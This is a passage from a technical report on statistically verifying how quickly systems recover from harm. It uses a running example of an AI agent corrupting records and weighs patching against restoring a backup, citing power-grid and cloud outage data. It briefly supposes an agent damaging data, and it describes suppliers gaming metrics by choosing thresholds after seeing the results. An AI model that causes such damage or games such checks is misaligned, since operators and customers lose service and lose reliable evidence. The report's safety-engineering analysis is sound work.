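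*Statistical model checking* estimates such quantities from simulated runs of a model and attaches a confidence level to the result. A method with 95% confidence gives a true statement for at least 95% of the samples it might draw. The same methods work on recorded incidents if the incidents are independent and future ones resemble them. Simulated runs are independent, but they depend on every assumption in the model. *Stochastic Model for Power Grid Dynamics*, for example, gives each line repair a constant time plus an exponential delay, a form it chose for simplicity and did not fit to repair data. Its simulated repair times therefore have a light tail, and drawing more runs does not change that.

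### Counting overruns

Suppose a specification requires recovery within a budget in 99% of cases, and n test recoveries all meet it. If the true chance of an overrun were above 1%, the probability of seeing no overruns would be below 0.99ⁿ. This bound falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 recoveries without an overrun support the claim at 95% confidence. If one recovery overruns, the evaluator needs 473 in total, and if two do, 628. At the same confidence level, showing that at least 95% of recoveries stay within budget takes only 59 recoveries without an overrun, while showing it for 99.9% takes 2,995.

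These numbers don't depend on the size of the model or the length of the tail. In the running example, patching meets a ten-hour budget in 98.95% of cases, just short of 99%. A test of 299 patches would wrongly pass it 4.3% of the time, within the permitted 5%.

The evaluator has to choose the number of runs before testing starts. Someone who keeps testing until 299 recoveries in a row meet the budget will eventually pass any system that sometimes meets it. Patching would pass after about 2,100 runs on average.

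The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the quantile. The longest of 299 recoveries is at least as long as the 99% quantile unless all 299 fall below it, which happens less than 5% of the time. In the running example, the longest is typically about 290 hours, while the true quantile is 11 hours. The limit is valid but loose because it is set by the longest of about three deep cases in the sample. With more runs, the evaluator can use a lower-ranked recovery and get a tighter limit.

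Many tools use less reliable methods. The textbook interval for a proportion has zero width when the sample contains no overruns, so after 20 recoveries without one it would put the probability of an overrun at exactly zero. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) surveyed the defaults of existing tools in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*. With a fixed number of runs, five of the eight tools that estimate probabilities used a method with a proven guarantee. Only two of ten did when the tool determined when to stop. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is based on the exact binomial distribution. It estimates any probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence with at most 9,701 runs, compared with 18,445 for a simpler bound that many tools use.

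Deriving a quantile from an estimated mean and standard deviation gives a much weaker bound than counting. Ji and colleagues show this for their drone with Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can exceed its mean by a given number of standard deviations. It guarantees only that at least half of the flights use less energy than the mean plus one standard deviation. For patching, with the mean and standard deviation known exactly, it puts the 99% quantile at no more than 283 hours.

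### A band around the whole distribution

An evaluator who wants to check many budgets with the same sample would normally have to divide the permitted 5% error among them. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, avoid this with the *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality*, or DKW. Let F(x) be the true chance that a recovery costs at most x, and F̂(x) the share of the k sampled recoveries that do. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by at most Δ at every x simultaneously, where

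Δ = √( ln(2/δ) / (2k) )

With 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, Δ is about 4.3 percentage points, so the true curve lies in a band that extends 4.3 points above and below the sampled one. The same 95% confidence applies to any bounds computed from the two edges of the band, including bounds on several quantiles at once.

Their largest test model, called coupon, has 17 billion states, and the cost is a number of draws:

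| Runs | Mean: estimate and interval | 30% quantile: estimate and interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.11 (10.08 to infinity) | 10 (9 to 11) |
| 1,000 | 12.90 (11.82 to infinity) | 10 (10 to 11) |

The quantile has upper and lower limits, but the mean has only a lower limit. The quantile interval may not shrink to a point, however large the sample. If a cost is equally likely to be 1 or 2, its median is 1, but a sound upper limit from the band will always be 2, because we can't establish from the sample that the chance of a 1 is at least 50% rather than slightly less.

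The band has the same width everywhere, which makes it inefficient for high quantiles. To bound the 99% quantile from above, its lower edge must reach 99%, so Δ can be at most one percentage point. This takes 18,445 runs at 95% confidence, and even then the limit is the longest recovery in the sample. The table gives typical upper limits for the 99% quantile of patching, which is 11 hours:

| Runs | Counting overruns | DKW band |
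|---|---|---|
| 299 | About 290 hours | None |
| 18,445 | About 25 hours | About 1,100 hours |
| 73,778 | About 14 hours | About 140 hours |
| 2 million | 12 hours | About 20 hours |

Counting therefore needs far fewer samples for a single high quantile. The band is more useful when the specification limits the whole curve or when nobody has chosen the budget yet.

An evaluator can also add runs until the band is narrow enough, but each look at the data adds a chance of error, which the evaluator must account for. Budde and colleagues (2025) divide the permitted error over successive stages, giving each stage half as much as the one before. The sample grows in proportion to the square of the stage number, which is fast enough for the band to keep narrowing.

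### Why a sample can't limit the mean from above

The lower edge of the band never reaches 100%, so the sample gives no information about a share Δ of recoveries, which could take any amount of time or money. Better statistical methods can't remove this problem. Suppose a type of damage occurs once in a million incidents and takes a million hours to repair. It adds one hour to the mean, and a sample of 1,000 incidents will almost certainly miss it. If the repair took a billion hours instead, it would add 1,000 hours to the mean and be just as hard to detect.

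The usual confidence interval, the sample mean plus or minus about two standard errors, can be much less reliable than its stated level when the mean depends on rare outcomes. Budde and colleagues (2024) tested it on a model whose mean comes from a rare, large reward. With 500 runs, the nominal 95% interval contained the true mean only about 39% of the time, which is also the chance that 500 runs include at least one outcome of probability 1 in 1,000.

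The same happens in the running example, where a batch of 100 patches contains no deep case 37% of the time. The sample mean is then close to 2 hours, and the usual interval runs from about 1.7 to 2.3, well below the true mean of 3.98. An analyst would see no sign of the error in such a sample, because the shallow recoveries take similar amounts of time.

The lower limit is still valid. The evaluator sets the largest Δ fraction of the sample values to zero, then averages the whole sample, zeros included. For 1,000 patches, this gives a lower limit of about 1.75 hours. The evaluator can use a lower limit to prove that a system violates a bound on its mean, but not that the system meets one.

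A known maximum cost limits how much the unexplained share can raise the mean. The evaluator replaces the lowest-cost share Δ of the sample with the maximum and averages again to get an upper limit on the mean. For example, the policy that patches up to five times and then restores from a safe copy never takes more than 10 hours. From 1,000 runs, the upper limit is typically about 2.55 hours, close to the true mean of 2.17. With a maximum of 500 hours, the same replacement would add about 21 hours to the sample mean. Capping recovery time therefore also greatly reduces the number of runs needed to verify the mean.

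In theory, a limit on run length can be calculated from a finite Markov chain itself, because its tail is light. Budde and colleagues (2024) calculate such a limit, a path length beyond which longer runs add almost nothing to the mean. For a chain with five states and a smallest probability of 0.05, the limit for an error of 1 exceeds 500 million steps. Combining that limit with the standard sample-size formula gives more than 10¹⁷ runs. Budde and colleagues present the result as proof that the problem is solvable and recommend the lower limit in practice.

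### CVaR depends on which end is bad

Budde and colleagues (2025) report two-sided intervals for CVaR, such as 7.28 to 9.21 for the 30% CVaR of the coupon model after 1,000 runs. These intervals are consistent with the obstacle above because their definition averages the *lowest* 30% of values, which suits rewards, where low outcomes are bad. Once the sample has located the 30% quantile, every value in that average lies below a known point. Their entropic risk also gives the most weight to low values.

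Bad recovery outcomes are the high-cost ones, so CVaR averages over the part of the distribution that a sample can't limit. A sample can't give an upper limit on the mean, so it can't give one on CVaR either, because CVaR is never lower than the mean. The band gives only a lower limit, which can be very weak. With 1,000 patches, the evaluator discards the 4.3% that took the most hours to recover from and averages the next 1%, which gives about 5 hours when the true CVaR is 200 hours.

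A known maximum cost helps less here than it does for the mean. With a cap of 500 hours and 1,000 runs, the upper limit on CVaR at 1% has to allow for 4.3% of outcomes reaching the cap. That is more than the worst 1%, so the limit is 500 hours. It drops below the cap only with at least 18,445 runs.

An evaluator who accepts an estimate without a guarantee still needs a large sample. Estimating the mean for patching to within 10%, with 95% probability, takes about 19,000 runs, and estimating CVaR at 1% to the same precision takes about 72,000. Both figures assume that the evaluator already knows how variable the deep cases are. With 1,000 runs, the standard error of the CVaR estimate is about 87 hours.

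### Simulating the rare branch more often

In a simulation, the evaluator can use *importance sampling*, which makes rare events common and corrects for this by weighting the results. Suppose the simulator draws deep damage half the time instead of 1% of the time. Each deep run counts with weight 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each shallow run with weight 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The weighted average is still an unbiased estimate of the true mean, but 100 runs contain about 50 deep cases. The standard deviation per run falls from 28 hours to about 3.4 hours. Estimating the mean to within 10% takes about 290 runs instead of 19,000, and estimating CVaR at 1% equally precisely takes about 1,100 instead of 72,000.

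The weights use the model's own probabilities, so the method can't correct errors in them. The modeller must also know which branch leads to long recoveries, because shifting the simulation towards the wrong one can make the estimate worse than plain sampling. *Importance splitting* leaves the probabilities unchanged. The simulator copies runs that are getting close to the rare event and continues each copy separately. Modes, the tool that Budde and colleagues (2025) extended, can combine rare-event simulation with its estimates of quantiles and CVaR. Neither technique works on recorded incidents, because nobody can rerun them.

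### Recoveries that had not finished

Records often end before the recovery does. The incident may still be open when someone extracts the data, or an agent may use up its allowed calls. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*, meaning that we know X exceeds some value but not what X is.

Suppose an operator watches each patched recovery for 24 hours, at which point just under 0.9% are still unfinished. Dropping those cases gives a mean of 2.01 hours, and counting them as 24 hours gives 2.21. The true mean is 3.98 hours. No analysis of the 24-hour records can determine it, because they don't show how long the deep cases last. The 99% quantile of 11 hours is unaffected, since it lies well inside the observed range.

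The *Kaplan–Meier estimator* uses all the records, even when they end at different times. At each step, it calculates the share of incidents still under observation that remain unresolved, then multiplies these shares together. For example, five of ten incidents recover in the first hour, two records stop unfinished after two hours, and one of the remaining three incidents recovers in the third hour. The estimated chance of still being down after three hours is 5/10 × 2/3, or 33%. Dropping the two incomplete records would give 2/8, or 25%.

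The estimator assumes that records are cut off for reasons unrelated to how the recovery was going. If an operator closes a ticket because the case looks hopeless, or an agent gives up when a repair goes badly, this assumption fails and the estimate is too optimistic. Irreversible harm is also a problem, because an incident that will never recover looks the same in the log as one that will recover next year.

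### Fitting a tail and extrapolating

Beyond the longest observed recovery, only an assumption about the shape of the tail can give an estimate. For a power tail, the usual choice is the *Hill estimator*. The analyst picks a threshold u, takes the m observations above it and computes

a = m / Σ ln(xᵢ / u)

If recoveries beyond *u* often last many times longer than *u*, the logarithms are large and the estimated exponent is small. Hartmann, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems*, use a version of this formula, although their printed equation omits the inverse of the sum. They choose the threshold that brings the fitted curve closest to the data. They report the exponent of the density, which is one higher than the tail exponent *a* used here, so a published exponent of 1.85 corresponds to *a* = 0.85 and an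 infinite mean.

The formula is reliable only if the observations are independent and the tail follows a power law above the threshold. Even then, the estimate has a standard error of about a/√m. With m = 100 observations above the threshold and an estimate of 1.1, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.9 to 1.3, so the mean could be finite or infinite.

The Hill estimator returns an exponent even when the data have no power-law tail. Patching time, for example, has a geometric tail, which has no power-law exponent. With a large sample, the Hill estimate for patching is about 0.5 at a threshold of 24 hours, 1.1 at 100 hours and 3.3 at 500 hours. An analyst who used only the 24-hour threshold would wrongly report an infinite mean. Plotting the estimate against the threshold reveals the problem, because the estimate would level off if the tail followed a power law.

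Extreme-value theory offers a more flexible fit. For a wide class of distributions, the amount by which X exceeds a high threshold approximately follows a *generalised Pareto distribution*, which has a scale s and a shape parameter ξ. The shape is 1/a for a power tail, 0 for an exponential one and negative for a tail with a maximum. In the running example, recoveries that pass 24 hours last about another 200 on average, with a shape close to 0. Since 0.887% of recoveries pass 24 hours, the estimated 99.9% quantile is

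24 + 200 × ln(0.887 / 0.1) ≈ 460 hours

which is correct, and adding 200 gives a CVaR at 0.1% of about 660 hours, also correct. The threshold again matters. Above 5 hours the sample mixes shallow and deep cases, and an exponential tail fitted to them would put the 99.9% quantile at about 190 hours. No fit can allow for a kind of damage that hasn't happened yet.

### Measured recovery times

Power grids have some of the best public data on recovery. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Typical models of the distribution system restoration process*, studied 74,360 outages at four US utilities, grouped into 23,033 events. For events with at least two outages, they measured the time from the first restoration to the last. These durations follow power-law tails above cut-offs of about five to seven hours, with exponents between 1.58 and 1.90, which implies a finite mean and an infinite variance.

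They also fit the same data with a model in which the duration is lognormal (its logarithm is normally distributed) given the number of outages in the event. Larger events take longer, and the mixture of small and large events produces the long tail. In the fitted model, the growth in duration with event size levels off, so the variance is finite. Both models fit the observed range, but they differ for outages much longer than any in the data, so a CVaR at a very small t would depend on which one the analyst chose.

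This disagreement is old. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) compared several distributions for restoration times. It ruled out the exponential but could not distinguish a power law from a lognormal (p = 0.70) or a Weibull distribution (p = 0.74), and found that a power law with a cut-off fit slightly better (p = 0.06). Researchers also disagree about the best fit within a single event. *How long is a resilience event in a transmission system?* (2022) found that a lognormal describes restoration times on high-voltage lines reasonably well. Ahmad and Dobson rejected it for local distribution networks because it overestimates how long the last repairs took.

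Hartmann and colleagues studied failures of individual generators, lines and transformers in Europe and North America. Of their 16 fits to outage duration, 12 have a tail exponent of 1 or less, which, taken literally, implies an infinite mean. Transformer outages at one US operator have an exponent of 0.09, so multiplying a duration by ten lowers the probability of exceeding it by only 19%. At some point an operator replaces the transformer, so such a fit can't hold indefinitely. One of the fits restricted to outages over 24 hours has a density exponent of 0.97, which is impossible for an unbounded distribution because the total probability would be infinite.

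A lognormal distribution always has a finite mean, but a sample may still estimate it badly. *Using historical utility outage data to compute overall transmission grid resilience* (2019) fits line restoration times with a lognormal whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 2.43. In that fit, the mean is 19 times the median, and the slowest 1% of restorations account for about 54% of the mean. Even with 10,000 records, the sample mean would have a standard error of 19% of the true mean. *Exploratory analysis of high-resolution power interruption data reveals spatial and temporal heterogeneity* (2019) found a much narrower lognormal, with a geometric mean of 95 minutes and a mean only about 1.8 times that. It warns that its sampling interval blurs interruptions shorter than 30 minutes.

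| Data | Fit | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration events, four US utilities | Power tail, exponent 1.58 to 1.90 | Finite | Infinite |
| The same events | Lognormal for each event size | Finite | Finite |
| Generator outages, 8 fits | Power tail, exponent 0.83 to 1.15 | Infinite in 5 | Infinite in all |
| Transmission outages, 8 fits | Power tail, exponent 0.00 to 1.37 | Infinite in 7 | Infinite in all |
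| Line restoration, 2019 | Lognormal, spread 2.43 | 19 times the median | Finite |

Records of computing outages are smaller. In *Cloud Uptime Archive*, Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues (2025) collected failures of web, cloud and gaming services between 2007 and 2024. They use the 95th percentile for the tail because each service has at most hundreds of failures, and the 99th would reflect only the worst few. This matches the counting rule, which requires 59 records to bound a 95% quantile and 299 to bound a 99% quantile. They found that the median recovery time has not improved in 20 years, but the 95th percentile is 4 to 10 times shorter for recent services than for older ones.

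The archive also shows how much the measurements depend on who reports a failure. During a GitHub failure in July 2020, the operator began investigating at 4:06 UTC and identified the cause at 5:53, before most users had woken up and noticed. Users' reports would have put the start of the outage later. Users and operators also reported largely different sets of minor failures.

Reliability engineers disagree about whether to use the mean at all. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report by Davidovič, uses simulation to argue that mean time to recovery is poorly suited to decisions or trend analysis. According to slides published by USENIX, its data came from three companies with 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents. Nash (2022) reached a similar view in *Tales from the VOID*, using nearly 2,000 public incident reports from 660 organisations. InfoQ reports that 53% of incidents in that database ended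 within two hours, with a long tail of slower ones. The running example shows the difficulty with using the mean, since two batches of 100 patches from an unchanged system have means that typically differ by about 4 hours, as much as the mean itself.

In *measuring incidents*, jabenninghoff agrees that the mean misleads but argues against abandoning data on duration and cost, since simulation can still show whether a change is larger than chance would produce. That objection is fair for typical recoveries, which medians track well, but claims about the tail need a direct count of long recoveries.

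Where data are scarce, some analysts compute results under several plausible tails. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) models the length of cloud interruptions with three Weibull distributions that have the same mean, but in which the hourly chance of recovery falls, stays constant or rises over time. The 99% quantile is about 10.6, 4.6 and 3.1 times the mean, respectively. An evaluator could run the same comparison on a recovery bound and report the least favourable result.

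None of these measurements concerns harm done by an AI agent. The closest are the 129 errors in *SecondChance*, which does not measure hours out of service. Those errors are not a random sample of real incidents. Even if they were, and all 129 recoveries had stayed within budget, they would support at most a claim that 97.7% of recoveries do so. The outage data suggest that long tails are common where people and machines repair things together, but we don't yet know how agents' recoveries compare.

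### Checking a tail claim against later incidents

Once a system is in service, its operator can check a claimed quantile by counting overruns, as bank supervisors do. Checking CVaR also requires the length of each overrun, and overruns are rare. Suppose about 1% of recoveries pass 11 hours, and a supplier claims that these last another 100 hours on average when they really last another 200. In 300 incidents, the operator would see about three overruns, and a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the error only about 39% of the time. To detect it 90% of the time, the operator would need about 18 overruns, or 1,800 incidents.

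Forecasters usually compare forecasts with a score that is best on average when the forecast is correct, such as squared error for the mean. Such scores exist for quantiles, and for a quantile and CVaR together, but not for CVaR alone. A supplier who reports a CVaR should therefore also report the quantile at the same level, so that the forecast can be compared with others.

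## Choosing the objective and writing the bound

Writing a bound on recovery takes six decisions, which are easiest to make in the order given here because each narrows the options for the next. The writer sets the probability of recovering at all, chooses the unit the promise covers, determines who bears any overrun, picks a measure, sets its level, and states the assumptions behind the numbers.

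### Recovery probability and unit of exposure

The recovery probability comes first because any chance of irreversible harm makes the mean, CVaR and entropic risk infinite. Budget probabilities, quantiles at levels below the recovery probability, and capped costs remain usable. Another option is to limit the probability of irreversible harm separately and apply the cost bound only to kinds of damage with a known fix. This works only if somebody can tell the kinds apart when the harm occurs, because sorting cases by their outcome would average only over successful recoveries.

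The bound may cover one incident, one system or one year. Patching restores the service within ten hours in 98.95% of incidents. If an operator has 100 independent incidents a year, the chance that every recovery that year takes at most ten hours is only about 35%. To achieve this in 99% of years, each recovery would need a 99.99% chance of finishing within ten hours. A per-incident bound also doesn't account for how often harm occurs, so an agent that corrupts the records ten times as often has the same 98.95%.

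Whether the objective covers one decision or many can change which action looks best. In LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), the philosopher Johanna Thoma uses self-driving cars as an example. Someone choosing a driving style for one car has to take the behaviour of all other cars as given, while someone choosing for the whole fleet can ask which styles are safest together. She argues that the difference can matter even if the cars don't affect each other, as long as the outcomes are uncertain.

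### Who bears an overrun

Suppose a contract makes the supplier pay for the first 24 hours of an outage and leaves the rest to the customer. The supplier then pays for an average of 2.21 hours per incident if it patches, compared with 5 if it restores. Patching also leaves the customer to bear an average of 1.77 hours, all from the 0.9% of incidents that last more than a day. A supplier that minimises its own expected cost will patch, and a bound on that cost gives little information about how long customers wait.

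*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a set of three papers from Rethink Priorities, treats the agent's attitude to risk as part of its alignment with the user. It compares two models, one in which the agent is the user's proxy and one in which it is an off-the-shelf tool. It also points out that developers have their own duties, which their agents' risk attitudes affect. The customer may need to agree to the recovery budget before the agent acts. Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, an agent taking an action with a bounded, knowable repair cost must ask first or stay within an already approved budget.

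If many parties face similar overruns, they may be able to pool them through insurance or a compensation fund. The choice between bounding the mean and bounding the tail depends largely on whether pooling works.

### Risk neutrality and tail aversion

Thoma argues in *Risk imposition by artificial agents* that how an agent should treat risk depends on whom it acts for, which she calls the moral proxy problem. An agent acting for an individual user might need to be risk averse, but one acting for its designer or distributor, who answers for many similar choices, should be risk neutral in each, because this almost certainly gives better results overall.

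The running example supports the risk-neutral position when incidents are numerous and independent. The chance that patching takes longer in total than restoring is about one in eight over 1,000 incidents and less than one in a thousand over 10,000. A tail limit that ruled out patching would add about an hour of recovery time per incident to prevent outages that the operator could absorb.

Now suppose the operator has 100 incidents a year and any outage of more than 72 hours would put it out of business. Patching saves an average of 102 hours a year, but it gives about an even chance of such an outage within the year, and the saved time is no use if the operator closes. Similarly, other customers' quicker recoveries don't help a customer who loses the service for 200 hours, unless somebody passes on part of the gain. Money can't easily make up for some losses, such as a missed medical appointment.

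The mean is a reasonable objective for many small, independent harms whose costs the operator can pool. Limits on tail risk suit harms that are rare, correlated or too large for whoever bears them to absorb. The *Resources* article *Are catastrophes insurable* lists three obstacles to pooling: fat tails, the tendency of severe losses to happen together, and *microcorrelations*, correlations that are negligible individually but dangerous when many add up.

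Microcorrelations are the easiest to miss. *Micro Correlations and Tail Dependence* (Cooke, Kousky and Joe, 2010) shows that adding up many losses amplifies small correlations, and reports this effect in US flood claims. Suppose that every pair of patched incidents has a correlation of 0.01. Over 1,000 incidents, the standard deviation of the total is about 2,900 hours, compared with about 890 if the incidents were uncorrelated. Adding more incidents hardly reduces the relative spread, because the standard deviation never falls below about 70% of the expected total. The totals of two operators with 1,000 incidents each would have a correlation of 0.91, so the operators could do little to insure each other.

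Few incident logs are large enough to detect a correlation of 0.01, so an operator has to look for common causes instead, such as a model or an update that all its agents share. A lecture at Gresham College (2026) traces two British market failures, the loss of home insurance on the Norfolk coast and the collapse of an energy supplier, to risks that had stopped being independent.

### The five objectives

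| Objective | What a limit promises | What it misses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average cost over many recoveries | How bad one recovery can be | Certain recovery, and a known tail or a maximum cost |
| Budget probability | The share of recoveries within a budget | How far the others overrun | A budget with a reason behind it |
| Quantile | A budget that is enough for a stated share | How far the others overrun | A level below the probability of ever recovering |
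| CVaR | The average cost of the worst share t | How costs vary within that share | Certain recovery and a credible model of the longest cases |
| Entropic risk | A limit on exponentially weighted costs, which also limits the chance of very large ones | An everyday meaning | A light tail, and a value of g with its unit |

A budget probability suits a harm that changes in kind at a particular moment, such as when a clinic's paper records run out. A quantile suits a planner who needs to know how much time to reserve. CVaR suits a long outage in which every extra hour does further damage. Entropic risk is mainly useful for finding candidate policies.

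### Setting the level

For CVaR, the number of incidents in the unit of exposure is a useful guide to the share t. The longest of n independent recoveries has an average length of at most CVaR at level 1/n, because looking only at the longest makes no outcome more than n times as likely as before, and CVaR is the highest mean that such a change can produce. For an operator with 100 patched incidents a year, the 1% CVaR of 200 hours is therefore an upper bound on the average length of the year's longest outage, which is actually about 160 hours.

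The mathematics can't determine the longest acceptable outage. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that a safety specification should encode societal risk criteria, ideally chosen through collective deliberation. On this view, the system's engineers shouldn't choose the limit alone when the public would bear the harm. They can still show what each limit would require, for example that a 12-hour limit on the worst 1% of outages rules out repeatedly patching the system until it works.

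### Why an expected cost may need a cap

Dalrymple and colleagues allow a specification to include bounded reward functions but not unbounded evaluations of the state of the world, so that satisfying it completely is at least conceivable. A limit such as "the mean recovery time is at most 4 hours" meets this condition, while an instruction to make the mean as low as possible leaves room for improvement after any real repair.

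Even with the 4-hour limit, the cost has no upper bound, so the verdict may depend on events too rare for anyone to model well. Capping the cost at M, so that the specification uses the smaller of X and M, removes this dependence. It also makes the mean finite when some harms are irreversible.

The cap can hide the cases that matter most. The table compares patching in the running example with a version in which deep damage is beyond repair:

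| Cap M | Mean, deep repairs slow | Mean, deep damage beyond repair |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2.21 | 2.22 |
| 100 hours | 2.77 | 2.98 |
| 1,000 hours | 3.97 | 11.98 |
| No cap | 3.98 | Infinite |

With a 24-hour cap, the means differ by less than a minute, even though one system always recovers and the other never recovers in 1% of incidents. A capped mean therefore has to be reported with a recovery probability. The cap also removes any reason to finish a repair after hour 24, because recovering at hour 30 and never recovering both count as 24 hours.

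The cap on recovery time is easiest to defend when it matches something that actually ends the outage. If the operator can always rebuild the service from scratch in 100 hours, then it is realistic to count any failed repair as 100 hours. A 24-hour cap that comes only from the supplier's contract doesn't shorten the outage, and any hours beyond the first 24 are left out of the objective.

### Stating the assumptions with the bound

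Dalrymple and colleagues compare this step with other safety-critical industries, where developers must list the premises behind their claim to meet a risk threshold, and regulators can then challenge those premises. For a recovery bound, the premises include the recovered set, when the clock starts, the policy, the transition probabilities, the independence of incidents and the period the claim covers.

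Giving a range for an uncertain probability is more honest than a single value, but someone still has to choose the range. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a rule based on Bayesian probabilities for competing theories of the world. The evaluator multiplies each theory's probability, given the data, by the chance of harm under that theory. The theory with the largest product supplies the bound, which a verifier can use as a threshold.

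Suppose the incident records leave a 70% probability that 1% of damage is deep and a 30% probability that 5% is. The chance that patching overruns ten hours is 1.05% under the first theory and 4.85% under the second. Multiplying each chance by its theory's probability gives 0.73% and 1.45%, so the evaluator uses the second theory's 4.85%. Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough independent data, the value chosen this way is at least as high as the true chance, provided that the true theory was among the candidates, but they don't say how much data is enough. Their lemma covers only bounded quantities, such as the chance of missing a budget or a capped mean, so it doesn't apply to an uncapped mean.

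A specification can also set a separate bound for each set of conditions. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) gives the example of a commuter who doesn't know whether there is a train strike or a road accident. The commuter must arrive with probability 0.95 within 40 minutes if the trains run, 50 if there is only a strike, and 75 if there is both a strike and an accident. One strategy meets all three limits. The commuter waits for the train at most twice, then goes home and drives, switching to a slower road if the traffic twice fails to move. An operator could similarly allow ten hours normally and 24 when the backup server is overloaded, and require one policy that meets both limits without knowing which applies.

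### A full specification for the running example

The following specification covers one incident, from the moment the agent corrupts the records until they are correct and the service is running:

- The service recovers with probability 1.
- It recovers within 10 hours with probability at least 0.98.
- The worst 1% of recoveries take at most 12 hours on average.

It assumes that a restore takes 5 hours from an intact backup, that at most 5% of damage is deep, and that each patch to deep damage succeeds with probability at least 0.002. The table checks both actions against the running example's own probabilities and against the least favourable ones that these assumptions allow:

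| Requirement | Patching, example's values | Patching, least favourable values | Restoring, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery probability of 1 | Met | Met | Met |
| At least 98% within 10 hours | 98.95%, met | 95.0%, missed | 100%, met |
| Worst 1% average at most 12 hours | 200 hours, missed | About 1,300 hours, missed | 5 hours, met |

With the example's values, patching fails only the CVaR requirement. With the least favourable values, it also fails the ten-hour requirement, which it can meet only if at most about 2% of damage is deep.

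The requirements overlap. A finite CVaR implies that recovery happens with probability 1, and a CVaR of at most 12 hours at the 1% level implies that 99% of recoveries finish within 12 hours. The CVaR limit doesn't imply the ten-hour requirement, since repairs could take 11 hours in 2.5% of incidents and still meet it. Stating the recovery probability separately lets readers tell, when a check fails, whether some harms are irreversible or just slow to repair.

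The specification applies to the policy that the operator installs. If the agent can still choose its own policy, every policy it could choose has to meet the specification, so the operator has to remove the option of patching or change what happens after a patch.

In a larger model, a program may have to search for a policy that meets several requirements at once. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, give a polynomial-time method for limits on the mean, the quantile and CVaR when a run's value depends only on its final state. The method solves one linear programme for each possible value of the quantile. A capped recovery cost fits this form if every step has a positive cost and the modeller first adds the cost so far to the state. The problem becomes NP-hard with separate CVaR limits on several kinds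 of cost, such as hours and lost orders.

A policy that meets a combined specification may have to choose at random, but randomising can also make the tail worse. At t = 74.5%, patching and restoring both have a CVaR of 5 hours. An agent that tosses a coin between them has a CVaR of about 5.7 hours, because the worst 74.5% of its outcomes include every restore and the slowest patches but leave out many of the quick patches. Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove that if CVaR is the only requirement, there is always an optimal policy that doesn't randomise.

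### Keeping the backup

So far, the specification forces a choice between a repair that is usually quick and one that is never very slow. The operator can avoid the choice by changing the system to keep a safe copy of the backup. An agent that patches for up to 4 hours, and then restores if the service is still down, has a mean recovery time of

1 + 0.505 + 0.257 + 0.134 + 5 × 0.0717 ≈ 2.25 hours

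where the first four terms are the chances that each hour of patching is needed, and 0.0717 is the chance that all four attempts fail. Recovery never takes more than 9 hours. The policy meets all three requirements with room to spare, and its mean is well below those of both patching until it works (3.98) and restoring at once (5).

Randour and colleagues describe the same kind of fallback for their commuter, who must arrive within an hour. Driving takes 33 minutes on average but sometimes 71, the train can be delayed indefinitely, and cycling always takes 45. The best strategy is to try the train and, after three delays in a row, go home and cycle. This strategy takes about 37 minutes on average and never more than 58.

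To find such a strategy, their algorithm adds the cost so far to the state, removes every action that could lead to a total above the maximum, and minimises the mean cost over the remaining actions. With a 9-hour maximum, the agent can patch only while at least 6 hours remain, one for the attempt and five for a restore, so it stops after four patches.

The 9-hour maximum doesn't depend on any of the repair probabilities. If 10% of damage were deep instead of 1%, the mean would rise from 2.25 hours to 2.86, whereas patching until it worked would average 21.8 hours. A short recovery also leaves less time for the world model to go wrong.

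The maximum depends on the backup working. If 2% of restores fail for reasons unrelated to the damage, about 0.14% of incidents end without a working restore, since only 7.17% need one. But if whatever makes damage deep also spoils the backup, that share rises to about 0.98%, and the cap fails in the cases where the operator needs it. The operator should therefore store the backup where the agent's error can't reach it.

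Waghmare and Sufi require the system to confirm the saved copy before the agent acts. In their file tests, the system withheld the edit every time no copy was available. The equivalent here is to start the 5-hour restore at once if the service can't confirm a separate copy. The operator should also rehearse the restore under realistic conditions. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the documented way to undo a commit in Git, a version-control program, worked in ordinary cases but lost the record of an unfinished merge in both cases that had one.

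Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a trustworthy backup system for a related reason. If monitoring shows that the world model is wrong, switching off the AI may itself be dangerous, so something simpler has to bring the system to a safe state. The restore can do this if it doesn't rely on the agent that caused the damage.

### Errors to look for in review

A claim that patching "takes 2 hours on average" may average only over the incidents that recovered, in a system where one incident in a hundred never does. The reviewer should compare the number of harms with the number of recoveries in the average and ask what happened to the rest. Incidents that the agent handed to a person, or that somebody closed without a fix, are easy to leave out.

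**Choosing the budget after seeing the results.** The 98.9% quantile of patching time is 10 hours and the 99.2% quantile is 45. A supplier who sees both figures can make the system look more than four times as fast by choosing 98.9% instead of 99.2%. Setting the budget at a sample's own 98th percentile is also misleading, because the true share of cases that finish within that budget is below 98% about half the time. The reviewer should look for a budget, level and number of test runs that the supplier fixed in advance, or ask for a new sample.

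**Pushing losses just past a threshold.** Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy which tracks harm well in normal conditions can stop doing so once a system optimises for it. Suppose one repair takes 10 hours in 98% of incidents and 500 in the rest, while another takes 8 hours in 97% and 11 in the rest. Only the first meets the ten-hour requirement, although it averages 19.8 hours and the second averages 8.1. A specification with only that requirement would select the first repair, but the CVaR limit of 12 hours rules it out.

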